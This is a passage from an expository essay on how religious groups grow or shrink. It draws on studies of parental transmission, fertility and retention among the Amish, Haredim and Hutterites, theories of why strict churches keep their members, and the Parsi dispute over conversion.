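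Weaker parental influence does not seem to explain the decline in religious attendance. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance* (Storm and Voas, 2012) used a 2008 survey of nearly 60,000 people in 40 countries, who reported how often they attended services and how often their parents had. Of these respondents, 46.5 percent attended less often than their parents, and 21.9 percent attended more often. Parents' habits predicted their children's about equally well in religious and secular countries, and among young and old respondents. Americans attended more than Britons by nearly the same amount whether their parents had gone every week or never, which suggests that British parents had about as much influence as American parents.

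So children in secular countries seem to follow their parents about as closely as children elsewhere, but they also grow up influenced by a less religious society. This resembles the models in which children who do not take after their parents copy some other adult. The evidence relies on people remembering how often their parents worshipped, although Storm and Voas argue that people seldom forget such a regular part of childhood.

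Newer work also links home life to whether people keep their religion, but it doesn't show that argument has much effect. *Passing the Torch* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) examined Americans aged 25 and over who had grown up Christian. Of those whose parents had both attended church weekly, 41 percent did so as adults, compared with 29 percent of those with only one parent who had attended regularly (reported in Christian Daily, *Study finds parental faith practices linked to adult church attendance*). Retention was also higher among those who had good relationships with their parents. These are correlations, and the report's co-publisher, Communio, works with churches and has an interest in the subject. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025), a separate Pew study, similarly found that people with positive religious experiences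 in childhood were the most likely to have kept their faith, according to a summary by Word&Way.

Governments can also disrupt the passing of religion from parents to children. In eastern Germany, half of the people born between 1985 and 2003 had parents who were already non-religious. In the west, about 70 percent of that age group belong to a religious denomination and have at least one parent who does. The University of Münster's *Families play a key role in passing on religion* attributes this difference partly to the anti-religious policies of the former communist state.

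### Why the same fertility gap can have opposite effects

Suppose that religious women everywhere have 2.7 children and other women have 1.7, as Christians and the unaffiliated did worldwide. Suppose also that 5 percent of children from non-religious homes become religious, which is about the British rate. The extract *An Analysis of No Religion* cites British survey data in which roughly 95 percent of people brought up without religion stay that way, while 45 percent of those brought up Christian end up with none. In three imaginary countries, where everyone who leaves religion becomes unaffiliated, the next generation would look like this:

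| Country | Religious share now | Retention | Religious share after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 36% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 57% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 84% |

Countries A and B differ only in retention. At these birth rates, a religious population that makes up half the country must keep about 78 percent of its children in the faith to maintain its share. Country A's retention is similar to Britain's, so even large religious families would not prevent a rapid decline there.

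Country C has the same birth rates and retention as B, but its religious share falls because it has so few non-religious families whose children could become religious. It loses a tenth of the many children raised in religious families and gains a twentieth of the few raised in non-religious ones. If the rates stayed the same, B and C would both end up about 76 percent religious. The same rates can therefore raise the religious share in one country and lower it in another, depending on each country's starting share.

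In the United States, a widening fertility gap may not make up for the people who leave religion. The Institute for Family Studies' *America's Growing Religious-Secular Fertility Divide* found that birth rates after 2007 fell much more among non-religious Americans than among devout ones. It estimated that religious Americans would need about 2.4 children each to offset these losses, and that some religious groups would need more.

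## Communities that grow through large families

Some religious communities have far more children than they need to replace the people who leave. Amish women, for example, have about six children each. The Amish are a Christian group that began in German-speaking Europe and now lives in the North American countryside. They travel by horse and buggy and restrict their use of technology. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have families just as large. Most of them live in Israel, and many Haredi men spend years studying religious texts instead of working. The Hutterites, like the Amish, come from the Anabaptist movement of the sixteenth century, but they live in colonies and hold their property in common. Their colonies are mostly on the plains of Canada and the United States.

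| Community | Size | Children per woman | Retention | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 421,200 (2026) | 6.1 | about 85% or more | about 22 years |
| Haredim in Israel | 1.31 to 1.45 million (2025) | 6.2 to 6.5 | about 86% | 17 to 20 years |
| Hutterites | 58,392 (2024) | 4.8 in 1990, probably fewer now | uncertain, perhaps 85 to 90% | at least 48 years |

### The Amish

The count of 421,200 comes from Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), which draws on almanacs, settlement directories and reports from correspondents in community newspapers. The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but at the average growth rate since 2017, when there were about 318,390 Amish, the population would double in 22 years. At the latest year's rate of only 2.5 percent, it would take 28 years. A single year's figure from such sources is too rough to establish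 a slowdown.

The demographer Cory Anderson said in a Penn State interview that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that married women have 7.2 by age 50, based on records covering about 90 percent of the Amish. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff checked this kind of record against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, in *Amish fertility in the United States*. They identified likely Amish respondents by a combination of speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, having no telephone and farming. Both sources gave a fertility rate of just over six children per woman.

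About 85 percent of people born Amish stay, and Anderson found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, or about three per adult, of whom about 2.6 remain Amish. If a generation lasts thirty years, the population doubles roughly every 22 years, which is consistent with population counts.

Amish women marry at about 21, which leaves them many years to have children. Their preachers recommend marriage and large families, and the Amish take the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply" literally. Shetler and Anderson (2025) explain in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* that marriage and a first child also give a couple a standing that single and childless people have no equivalent way to gain. A man needs an orderly family to become a church leader, so the leaders themselves are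 examples of what the church teaches. Children also cost less than in most American families, since they usually finish school at about 14 and start work.

The Amish hold church services on one another's properties, visit often and limit their use of phones. Much of what a young couple hears about family size therefore comes from neighbours. Shetler and Anderson tested whether neighbours affect family size, using 5,706 households in Holmes County, Ohio, one of the two largest Amish settlements. In strict churches, couples who had finished having children had larger families if they lived near a church leader. In lenient churches, the pattern appeared only among couples in their main childbearing years. These data can't show that the leaders influenced anyone, because couples who want many children may prefer to live near a leader.

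The Amish are only partly isolated from the rest of American society. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018) notes that most Amish accept spacing births and, to a limited extent, controlling how many children they have. Their farms and businesses must also make money. In the 2000s their fertility rose and fell roughly with the national rate, though at a much higher level, so the conditions that lead other Americans to delay having a child seem to affect the Amish too.

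Land is the most obvious limit on their growth. Farming families have more children than other Amish families, but farmland has become expensive around the older settlements and most households no longer farm. In one large Ohio settlement, the average number of children women had borne fell from 5.3 to 4.85 between 1988 and 2015, as fewer families farmed. Many Amish have responded by moving. They founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland first among the reasons for such moves, followed by specialized work off the farm. Amish women still average six children, so the shift from farming to wage work seems to lower their fertility slowly, if at all.

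### The Haredim

Researchers disagree about how many Haredim live in Israel. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025), published by the Israel Democracy Institute, gives 1.45 million, or 14.3 percent of Israel's population, with growth of 4.2 percent a year. At that rate the Haredi population doubles every 17 years. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) gives 1.31 million and growth of 3.45 percent, which doubles the population every 20 years. Its count comes from an algorithm that infers who is Haredi from government records, including where people live and which schools they attended. The gap of about 140,000 people probably lies mostly at the edges of the community, where it is hard to say who belongs. Regev and Miletzky's institute openly opposes using population figures to portray the Haredim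 as a threat to Israel, which is a reason to check its lower count independently.

Haredi fertility is high but has fallen, according to both reports. Cahaner and Malach give 7.5 births per woman for 2003–2005 and 6.5 for 2021–2023, compared with 2.2 among other Jewish women. Regev and Miletzky's current figure is 6.2, ranging from 7 among Hasidic Jews to 5.3 among Haredim of North African and Middle Eastern origin. About 13.5 percent of young Haredim leave the community, while 1.5 percent of other young Jews join it. JPR, a research institute that studies Jewish populations, attributes Haredi growth worldwide to very high fertility combined with very low mortality.

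Haredi women first marry at about 22 on average, and men at 23. By their late twenties, only 9 percent of Haredim are still single, compared with 64 percent of other Israeli Jews. Families also spend little on each child. Haredi households spend 3,653 shekels per person a month, while other Jewish households spend 6,284. Haredi shops sell goods cheaply and sometimes give them away, and community funds called gemachs make interest-free loans. A third of Haredi families are poor by the official measure, more than twice the rate among other Jews, but the gap in food insecurity is much smaller (25 percent against 19 percent). This suggests thrift and mutual help protect many families from the worst effects of low income.

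Haredi schools keep children within the community and leave many boys poorly prepared for work outside it. Only 16 percent of the boys take even one of Israel's school-leaving exams, compared with 86 percent of pupils in the state and state-religious systems. Many men go on to a yeshiva, a religious academy, and then study full time at a *kollel*, an academy for married men. Their wives often earn most of the family's income. Among Haredim aged 25 to 66, 81 percent of women and 54 percent of men have jobs.

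Unlike Amish life, this arrangement depends on public money. The number of men in yeshivas and kollels rose by 83 percent between 2013 and 2023, to 169,366. Cahaner and Malach think that more generous state support probably caused the rise, and that it also stopped the earlier movement of Haredi men into work. Subsidies may also affect births. Haredi fertility has been falling since 2004, the year after Israel sharply cut its child allowances, but other things changed over the same period. Regev and Miletzky attribute the fall to the rising cost of living, women's entry into more demanding professions and a growing concern for women's health. They also report that the married share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 fell from 46 percent in 2014 to about 35 percent in 2024, probably because many women now finish their training first.

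### The dispute over the draft

Most Israeli Jews must serve in the army, but for decades Haredi men could put off service for as long as they studied full time. In June 2024 Israel's High Court ruled that the exemption no longer had a legal basis and that the state could not keep funding yeshivas for students liable to the draft. Subsidized day care for those students' children was also challenged on the same grounds. The government refused to draw up a plan for enforcing the draft, which the Israel Democracy Institute called an unprecedented crisis. According to The Jerusalem Post, the government was instead advancing its own law on Haredi service when Cahaner and Malach's report came out.

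The war that began in October 2023 had made the exemption harder to defend, because other Israelis were serving long periods in the reserves. Only 2,560 Haredi men entered military service in 2024. Haredim make up 23.5 percent of those eligible, according to an Israel Democracy Institute study reported in Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*. The Bank of Israel calculated that recruiting 7,500 more Haredim a year would reduce reserve duty and eventually save the economy at least 9 billion shekels annually, or 0.4 percent of national output.

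Pressure to enlist has also discouraged Haredi men from working. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports that the army used payroll data to choose whom to call up, so a man with a registered job was more likely to receive a notice than one in a yeshiva. Some men kept studying, and others worked off the books. The employment rate of Haredi men fell from 55 to 54 percent in 2024, a small change that the war's economic effects could also explain.

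Nobody has yet shown an effect on births. According to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Jewish Births Surge in 2026, Defying Fertility Slump Across Wealthy World* (2026), Jewish women in Israel had 66,753 babies in the first half of 2026, 2.6 percent more than a year earlier. That total isn't limited to Haredim, so a rise among other Jews could hide a fall among them. Even a clear fall might mean only that couples who had lost their day-care subsidy were waiting longer before having another child. It would take many years to find out whether their families ended up smaller.

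Some researchers expect a steep decline anyway. Ynetnews' *For first time since Israel’s founding, population growth falls below 1%* reports an estimate that Haredi fertility will drop from 6.48 to 4.3 children per woman. The estimate extrapolates from the ages at which women are now having children, a method that can underestimate fertility when women are postponing children rather than having fewer. Haredi women are marrying later, so part of the expected drop could reflect later births.

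Growth puts long-term pressure on the subsidies. The average Haredi household pays a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households do, so as the Haredi share of the population rises, fewer taxpayers support each subsidized family. But growth also gives the Haredi parties more votes, which they can use to defend the payments. The two main parties' combined share of the national vote rose from 8.2 percent in 1992 to 14.1 percent in 2022.

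### The Hutterites

The Hutterites used to have larger families than the Amish or the Haredim. Hutterite women had more than ten births on average until the mid-twentieth century, and into the 1970s about 98 percent of children stayed. By 1990 the average had fallen to 4.8 births. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that researchers attributed the fall to later marriage, fewer children and more people leaving.

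The first detailed census of the Hutterites, based on their own 2024 directory, found 58,392 people in 544 colonies. In 2009 there were 483 colonies, with between 47,092 and 55,352 people if they were of typical size. At the growth rate implied by the lower estimate, the population would double in about 48 years, compared with almost two centuries at the rate implied by the higher one.

This growth is slower than the reported births and retention imply. The historian Steven Nolt, who directed the census, thinks that Hutterite retention has fallen since the 1970s but is similar to the 85 to 90 percent he estimates for the Amish and related groups. If women still had an average of 4.8 children and 85 percent of those children stayed, the population would double about once a generation. Either Hutterite families have become considerably smaller since 1990 or more people are leaving than Nolt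 believes.

Communal life removes some of the usual reasons for having few children. Members eat in a shared dining hall, and older girls and other women look after the youngest children while their mothers work. Because colonies hold property in common, another child makes little difference to what its parents can afford. The colony bears the cost instead, most heavily when it runs out of room. As a colony approaches 150 people, it starts planning to divide. It must buy land and build houses, barns and workshops at a new site, and about half its members move there. In one of the three main branches of Hutterites, members draw lots to decide who goes.

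The faster a colony grows, the sooner it must pay for another. A new colony of 75 people that doubled every 17 years, as the Haredim do on the faster estimate, would have 17 years to save for the next site. At the current Hutterite growth rate, it would have at least 48. Nolt suggests that standardized colony housing may also encourage smaller families, since a Hutterite couple can't add a room to the house as an Amish couple might. That would not by itself explain why Hutterites began to marry later.

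### Laestadians and the Quiverfull movement

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that strict religious groups with large families would make societies more religious. His examples included the Laestadians, a revival movement within Finnish Lutheranism, and Quiverfull, a loose movement of American evangelicals who reject birth control and welcome as many children as God gives them. The evidence since then that these two groups are growing through large families is weaker than it is for the Amish or the Haredim.

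Finland does not publish fertility rates for the Laestadians, so the best evidence comes from places where many of them live. One is Larsmö, a town of about 5,500 people on the west coast. In the 1980s Laestadian women had about 5.5 children each. Births in Larsmö in 2019 and 2020 suggest a rate between 3 and 3.5 children per woman. Some residents belong to other churches or to none, and they probably lower the town's average, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. The town's population was still growing fast enough to double in about 45 years. Many young people leave Larsmö when they grow up, but the population figures don't show whether they also leave the faith or just move away for university.

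Quiverfull was always small. Kaufmann estimated that its core had tens of thousands of people, and he expected it to have a wider influence through religious homeschooling, which he estimated involved one to three million Americans. If the core had 50,000 members in 2010 and doubled every 18 years, it would reach about 1.6 million by 2100, or half a percent of today's American population, so its importance depended on influencing other families.

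The homeschooling figures show little sign of that. The proportion of American pupils who were homeschooled rose from 2.2 percent in 2003 to 3.3 percent in 2016, then fell to 2.8 percent in 2019. By 2016 only about half of homeschooling parents gave religious instruction as one of their reasons, and 16 percent called it the most important. Vision Forum, a leading organization in the movement, closed in 2013 after its president resigned over an affair. None of this measures Quiverfull births, which no census records. The movement is hard to judge because it has no membership list, separate schools or territory of its own. The Amish and Hutterites can publish directories of their households, but an evangelical family that stops following Quiverfull teaching can stay in the same church and leave no record of the change.

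### Large families and other people's small ones

A group can grow faster than the surrounding population because its own families are large, because other families are small, or both. The Amish grow faster than other Americans mainly because of their own births. About 2.6 children per Amish adult stay in the community, while other Americans have 0.75 children per adult, based on the national rate of 1.5 children per woman that Anderson cites. Ignoring immigration, the ratio of Amish to other Americans therefore multiplies by about 3.5 each generation. If other Americans had enough children to replace themselves, it would still multiply by about 2.6.

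The Haredi share of Israel's Jewish population is growing, but other Israeli Jews slow that growth by averaging 2.3 births per woman, which is above replacement level. At Regev and Miletzky's rates, and ignoring switching into either group, the ratio of Haredim to other Jews rises about 2.3-fold each generation. It would rise about 3.6-fold if other Israeli Jews had as few children as Americans do.

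Muslims in Europe, by contrast, had about 2.2 children per woman between 2005 and 2010, barely above replacement, while other Europeans had about 1.5. Leaving migration and age structure aside, Muslims would have gained share mostly because other Europeans had so few children. Ostrobothnia, the Finnish region that includes Larsmö, could gain share in the same way even while its population shrinks. It recently had 1.66 children per woman, compared with 1.37 in Finland as a whole. At these rates and without migration, its population would eventually shrink by about a fifth each generation, but Finland's would shrink faster.

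A group that gains population share only because its neighbours have small families would stop gaining if those neighbours had more children. The Amish and the Haredim would continue to gain, but they have to find homes and incomes for populations that double every couple of decades. The Amish can look for cheaper land in another state, while the Haredim depend much more on a government whose other voters increasingly object to paying for men who neither work nor serve in the army.

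## Why demanding groups keep their members

The Amish and the Haredim grow because most of their children stay, even though both communities demand a lot of them. In 1972 Dean Kelley, who worked for the National Council of Churches, an association of American denominations, argued that heavy demands help make a church strong. According to the sociologist James Mathisen in *Tell Me Again*, Kelley wanted to call his book *Why Strict Churches Are Strong*, but his publisher insisted on *Why Conservative Churches Are Growing*.

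Kelley noticed that the Jehovah's Witnesses, the Seventh-day Adventists, the Nazarenes and the Mormons were growing while more tolerant and accommodating churches shrank. The growing churches were all *strict groups*, which demand sacrifices from their members and limit their lives outside the group. Kelley thought that people look to religion for the meaning of life and find an account of it more convincing when believing it requires sacrifice. He wrote "the stricter the stronger" and saw no point at which greater strictness would stop making a church stronger.

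### Why a church might gain from a costly rule

In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) offered an explanation that treats religion as a *club good*, which members produce and enjoy together, and doesn't depend on a special desire for meaning. Hymns sound better when the whole congregation sings, and sick members get more visits when more people are willing to make them. Because everyone benefits from what others do, some people are tempted to become *free riders*, who turn up for weddings and funerals and leave the work to the rest.

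A church can't easily measure devotion or charge for its services by the hour. But it can ban alcohol or require unusual clothes, and people who care little about the church will leave rather than comply. Those who stay also have fewer other things to do. A man who has given up drinking with his colleagues on Fridays may go to choir practice instead. Iannaccone's 1994 article defined strictness by this second effect, as the degree to which a group makes outside activities harder to pursue.

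Imagine a church with 100 adults. Sixty are devoted and give it five hours a week each, while the other 40 are half-hearted and give one, so the average is 3.4 hours. Each hour in this average is worth $10 a week to a devoted member, who relies on the church for friendship and help, but only $1 to a half-hearted one. The church then adopts rules that make every member give up some pleasures, and the devoted spend some of the freed time on church work.

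| Weekly cost of the rules to each member | Members who stay | Average hours given | Net weekly benefit to a devoted member |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 3.4 | $34 |
| $3 | 100 | 3.4 | $31 |
| $12 | 60 | 6 | $48 |
| $20 | 60 | 6.5 | $45 |
| $40 | 60 at first | 7 | $30 |

The $3 rule makes everyone worse off because the half-hearted still get $3.40 from the church, so they stay. At $12 they leave, and they don't come back because even the livelier church would be worth only $6 to them. The devoted pay $12 and still end up $14 better off than when they started. No free riders are left by then, so stricter rules mostly add to the cost. At $40 the devoted would do better in a lenient church like the one they began with, and they too would start to leave. Iannaccone therefore disagreed with Kelley's claim that stricter churches are always stronger. The best level of strictness depends on who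 the members are and what they would otherwise be doing.

The church in the example has also lost 40 percent of its members. It will grow only if its livelier services attract new people or its members raise enough children who stay.

### Tests in churches and in the laboratory

Iannaccone tested the idea on American denominations, using survey data on their members and experts' ratings of how strongly each denomination demanded a distinctive way of life. Members of the stricter denominations attended more services and gave more money, although they were poorer on average. They also belonged to fewer secular organizations, as expected if strictness leads members to replace outside activities with church ones.

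People choose their churches, so such comparisons can't separate the effect of a rule from the kind of person who accepts it. A laboratory experiment can separate them better. In a standard cooperation experiment, each person can keep money or put it into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out. An Oxford University Press blog post (2013) describes a version in which people could also choose their group. In "high sacrifice" groups, a dollar that someone kept was worth only 55 cents to them. The other 45 cents was wasted, but the rule helped the groups that adopted it, because free riders tended to avoid them and the people who joined had less to gain by keeping their money. The participants shared no creed, so costs can encourage cooperation without religious belief. But the experiment involved small sums and strangers, and nobody had to give up a friend or a career.

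Ferguson (2014), in *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, looked for the optimal level of strictness among more than 9,000 Protestant congregations in an American survey from 2000. One person in each congregation, usually the senior minister, reported how much its worship and teaching stressed abstaining from alcohol and premarital sex, and whether the number of regularly participating adults had risen by at least 5 percent since 1995. Ferguson then compared congregations within the liberal, moderate and conservative branches of Protestantism, controlling for factors including their size, age, advertising and local population growth.

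Conservative churches that put heavy stress on abstaining from alcohol had 73 percent higher odds of growing. Since about half of conservative churches were growing, this means roughly a 58 percent chance of growth instead of 44 percent. The odds were 55 percent higher among moderate churches, but Ferguson found no statistically significant difference among liberal ones. A separate survey had shown that liberal Protestants viewed drinking about the same way as people with no religion, so he concluded that a rule helps only when potential members already want some strictness about the behavior it covers. Stress on abstaining from premarital sex, which even liberal Protestants disapproved of more than the unaffiliated did, was associated with growth in all three branches.

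The result for liberal churches is uncertain because only 69 of them put heavy stress on alcohol. Their estimated odds of growth were 36 percent higher, and Ferguson's data can't rule out an effect as large as the one he found among moderates.

### Communes

Communes are a hard test of cooperation because members share work and property, and a commune with too many free riders can't feed itself. In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis published a comparison of 200 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. Twenty years after their founding, 39 percent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones.

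In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) asked whether demands on members explained why religious communes outlasted secular ones. They counted the demands made by 83 nineteenth-century communes, including rituals and constraints such as giving up meat, tobacco, private possessions or contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones, and the more a religious commune made, the longer it tended to last. Once they allowed for the number of demands, religious communes no longer had an advantage.

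In secular communes, however, extra demands made no difference to survival. This is a problem for Iannaccone's model, which he meant to apply to fraternities and political parties as well as churches. If a ban on tobacco works by driving out idlers, it should drive them out of a socialist commune too. Sosis favours the anthropologist William Irons's theory that religious practice is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment. In *Why aren’t we all hutterites?* Sosis considers how people come to accept the short-term hardship of such practices. People who believe that God requires a fast may hardly mind it, whereas they would resent it if they thought a committee had invented it.

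The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests that sacrifices for a belief also persuade onlookers. A girl who sees her father refuse well-paid work on the Sabbath has good reason to think he means what he says about it, and is more likely to believe it herself. On this account, strictness helps a group pass on its beliefs as well as choose its members. But the father's sacrifice is evidence only that he is sincere, not that his beliefs are true, since people have made sacrifices for incompatible creeds.

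Whether the nineteenth-century pattern still holds is uncertain. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on whether they survived after 1995. Larger and older communes were more likely to survive, and land ownership also affected survival. Religion could still have helped indirectly, for example by attracting more members. But Bader and colleagues point out that most earlier conclusions about religion and survival came from comparing two variables at a time, so an effect of size or property could have been mistaken for an effect of religion.

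### Why Haredi men study for so long

*Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (Berman 2000) is the best-known application of Iannaccone's model to a single community. Haredi men in Israel studied full time until they were 40 on average, and in the 1990s about 60 percent of those of prime working age were studying in a yeshiva instead of working, though many of their families were poor. They usually kept studying long after the army had lost interest in drafting them, so draft deferments can't fully explain this. Devotion to the texts doesn't fully explain it either, because Haredi men outside Israel, including followers of the same rabbis, seldom studied full time past 25.

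Berman argues that study signals commitment. Haredi communities insure their members against misfortune through loans and charity, so they need to keep out people who would take help and never give any. A man who gives up fifteen years of wages to study shows that he intends to stay. Some prohibitions also work like a tax on wages, because they make it harder to earn money outside or to enjoy spending it. Members then lose less income by spending time at home, which Berman thinks encourages Haredim's very large families. On this view, rising wages outside push a strict community to become stricter, because members have more to gain by drifting away.

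The model also predicts that if the government gives each student a monthly stipend, the community will demand more years of study. The stipend makes membership more attractive to the half-hearted, so the community has to ask for more to keep them out, and the extra years cancel much of the stipend's value. Berman (1998), an earlier version of the paper, argues that everyone could gain from policies that treated members and potential members alike.

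Yeshiva enrolment has risen recently under more generous state support. This fits Berman's model, but higher payments alone could also explain it. The main evidence that study is a signal is how long men continue after they are exempt from military service and how they differ from Haredim abroad. Both have other possible explanations. For example, a man who left school with little mathematics or English may still be studying at 38 because no employer would offer him much.

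### The dispute over strictness

The sociologist Gerald Marwell answered Iannaccone's 1994 article with a comment titled *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why* (1996). One reason for doubt is that strict churches can have more active members without strictness having strengthened them, as the imaginary church shows. If its 40 half-hearted members left and nobody else changed, average giving would rise from 3.4 hours to 5, but the total would fall from 340 hours to 300. A survey would show that members of the strict church gave more, though strictness had not made anyone more generous. The total rises to 360 hours only because those who remain give an extra hour each.

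Iannaccone's defenders can say that the devoted members are still better off, which was the original claim. Neither he nor Kelley set out to explain growth, which both regarded as a by-product of strength. Iannaccone later argued, with Daniel Olson and Rodney Stark, that churches need spare time and money to grow and that strict ones have more of both. Unlike the original claim, this argument depends on totals, so it holds only with the extra hour.

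It is also unclear whether strictness produces commitment or commitment produces strictness. Ferguson found the clearest effect of anti-alcohol teaching in churches whose potential members already disapproved of drinking, and for them the rule may not be a sacrifice. He suggests that it is both a sacrifice and a benefit. But if it is mostly a benefit, his finding supports a simpler theory, that churches grow when they offer what people nearby want. He also measured what churches stressed in their teaching, not how they treated members who drank. The commune studies are better on this point because Sosis and Bressler counted practices that communes required of everyone. However, a commune that lasted fifty years had more time to make rules, and more chance of leaving records of them, than one that failed after two. That can't be the whole explanation, because secular communes did not show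 the same link between rules and survival.

Some sociologists think Kelley was wrong to attribute the growth of conservative churches to strictness. Joseph Tamney argues that these churches did well by modernizing, and that their teachings and practices have changed since the 1950s. In *Does Strictness Explain the Appeal of Working-Class Conservative Protestant Congregations?* (2005), he reports that published case studies of congregations do not support the strictness theory, though most of them concern middle-class churches. Christian Smith, who studies American evangelicals, accepts part of Kelley's argument but thinks that strictness accompanies growth more often than it causes it. He adds that evangelicals have done well without being as severe as fundamentalists.

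Kelley also wrote that strict groups were the most successful at attracting new members. Reginald Bibby and Merlin Brinkerhoff, who studied conservative churches in Canada, replied in 1973 that most newcomers had come from other conservative churches. They called this the "circulation of the saints". If a Baptist family moves to a new town and joins the Nazarenes, the Nazarenes gain members without adding to the total number of people in strict churches.

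The most direct challenge came from Hout, Greeley and Wilde, who attributed most of the mainline decline to differences in births. Strictness may still explain part of the decline, however. About 13 percent of people raised in mainline churches moved to conservative ones throughout the period, while the proportion moving the other way fell from 15 to 10 percent. Conservative churches were keeping more of the people they raised, and several sociologists whom Mathisen consulted thought Hout and colleagues had made too little of this. But the change is not clear evidence for Kelley's argument. Ambitious Baptists used to become Episcopalians as they rose socially, and they may have stopped because being a Baptist no longer held them back.

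Births can't account for all of the link between strictness and growth. According to Ferguson, Jeremy Thomas and Daniel Olson found in 2010 that stricter congregations grew faster even after allowing for fertility. Ferguson's own measure covered about five years and counted only adults, so babies born in that time could not have affected it. If Berman is right that prohibitions lead people to have more children, strict rules also cause some of the growth that demographers attribute to births.

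### Retention since 2023

Recent American data do not show that strict churches reliably keep the children they raise. The Pew Research Center surveyed 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024 for its Religious Landscape Study. Of those raised as Latter-day Saints, 54 percent still belonged, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints forbids alcohol, tobacco, coffee and tea, asks members for a tenth of their income and sends many of its young people on missions. Among all Americans, 56 percent still held their childhood faith and 35 percent had switched, so about 62 percent of those two groups combined had stayed. People raised as Hindus, Muslims or Jews were also more likely to have stayed than those raised as Latter-day Saints, and many American Jews and Hindus live under few religious restrictions.

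Latter-day Saint retention was higher in Pew's earlier landscape studies, at 70 percent in 2007 and 64 percent in 2014, although each figure rests on only several hundred people. Deseret News (2025), which the church owns, attributes the decline partly to a general withdrawal from institutions, which has recently levelled off. That may well be right, but a demanding church was supposed to be better protected from such trends.

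The Jehovah's Witnesses are even harder to square with the idea that demanding groups keep their members. They refuse blood transfusions, do not celebrate birthdays and shun members who leave, yet in Pew's 2014 study only about a third of Americans raised as Witnesses still were. The Witnesses make up for these losses by recruiting adults door to door, and their growth was remarkable enough that Stark and Iannaccone wrote an essay to explain it.

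Low retention is consistent with Iannaccone's model, in which strict churches lose people who care little about them. Children don't choose the group they are born into, so some will be half-hearted, and strict rules give them a reason to leave. The people who remain should be unusually committed. Latter-day Saints fit this well, since they attend services more often than members of any other large religious group in the United States. The model thus explains the devotion of adult members better than it explains how many of their children will join.

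Broader comparisons support Kelley more. In 2014, 65 percent of Americans raised as evangelical Protestants were still evangelicals, while mainline churches had kept 45 percent of those raised in them. Evangelicals fell from 26 to 23 percent of American adults between 2007 and 2023–24, while mainline Protestants fell from 18 to 11 percent. Births and the age of members also contributed to these changes. Researchers disagree about whether the most committed believers are holding steady. Schnabel and Bock (2018) found that intense religion had persisted in the United States since the 1970s, apart from a temporary rise in the Reagan years. David Voas and Mark Chaves, using the same kind of survey data, thought it was shrinking.

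The Amish keep far more of their children than the Latter-day Saints do. One likely reason is that Amish rules make it harder to earn a living outside the group. A young Latter-day Saint who stops believing may already have a degree, a job and friends outside the church. In 1972 the Supreme Court exempted the Amish from compulsory schooling beyond the eighth grade, so an Amish man of twenty who has doubts usually has no high school diploma, and most of the people he could ask for work are Amish.

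## Missionary religions and closed faiths

The Amish let outsiders join, though hardly any do. Some religions, called *closed faiths*, admit only people born into them, while *missionary religions* seek converts. A small group gains share when r·R_H plus the number of converts per member per generation exceeds R_M. A religion's rules can change every term in this inequality except R_M.

| Rule on | Closed faith | Missionary religion | Term it changes |
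|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | By birth only | Open to anyone who accepts the faith | Converts per member |
| Marriage | Within the group | Outsiders may marry in, often after converting | R_H, and converts |
| Children of mixed marriages | Excluded, or accepted through one parent only | Accepted if raised in the faith | r |
| Exit | Marrying out may count as leaving | Leavers can return, though some religions punish them | r |

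A group's rule on who counts as a member by birth can greatly affect its growth. Suppose a group has 100 men and 100 women, 30 of each marry outsiders, and every couple has two children. If the group rejects children of mixed marriages, it has 140 children in the next generation. If it accepts those with a father in the group, it has 200, as many as if nobody had married out. If it accepts children through either parent, it has 260.

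### The Parsis

The Parsis descend from Zoroastrians (followers of the ancient Iranian prophet Zarathustra) who settled in western India between the eighth and tenth centuries. Under British rule they became a rich merchant community centred on Bombay, now Mumbai.

In 1903 R. D. Tata, a Parsi, married a Frenchwoman and had a high priest initiate her into Zoroastrianism. He claimed that she could then enter the fire temples and, when she died, have her body placed in the Towers of Silence, where Parsis leave their dead to the vultures. The trustees of the community's property disagreed, and Tata and six other Parsis sued them. According to the Bombay High Court's *Sir Dinshaw Manockji Petit And Ors. vs Sir Jamsetji Jeejeebhoy And Ors* (1908), the trustees held over 5.3 million rupees in charitable funds, as well as valuable land. The trustees granted that Zoroastrianism allowed conversion,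 but said that Parsis in India had never sought converts and that donors had not intended their gifts for converts.

The two judges ruled against Tata. They held that "Parsi" was an ethnic term and that a convert who was not a Parsi could not benefit from Parsi trusts, but they did not forbid conversion, as Sharafi explains in *Judging Conversion to Zoroastrianism*. Both judges had at first urged a settlement that would have allowed limited conversion. The leading expert witness, the priest J. J. Modi, had drafted a report in favour of it, but in court he opposed it. He feared that lower-caste converts would drain the community's wealth, and that Parsi men would marry out and leave Parsi women without husbands.

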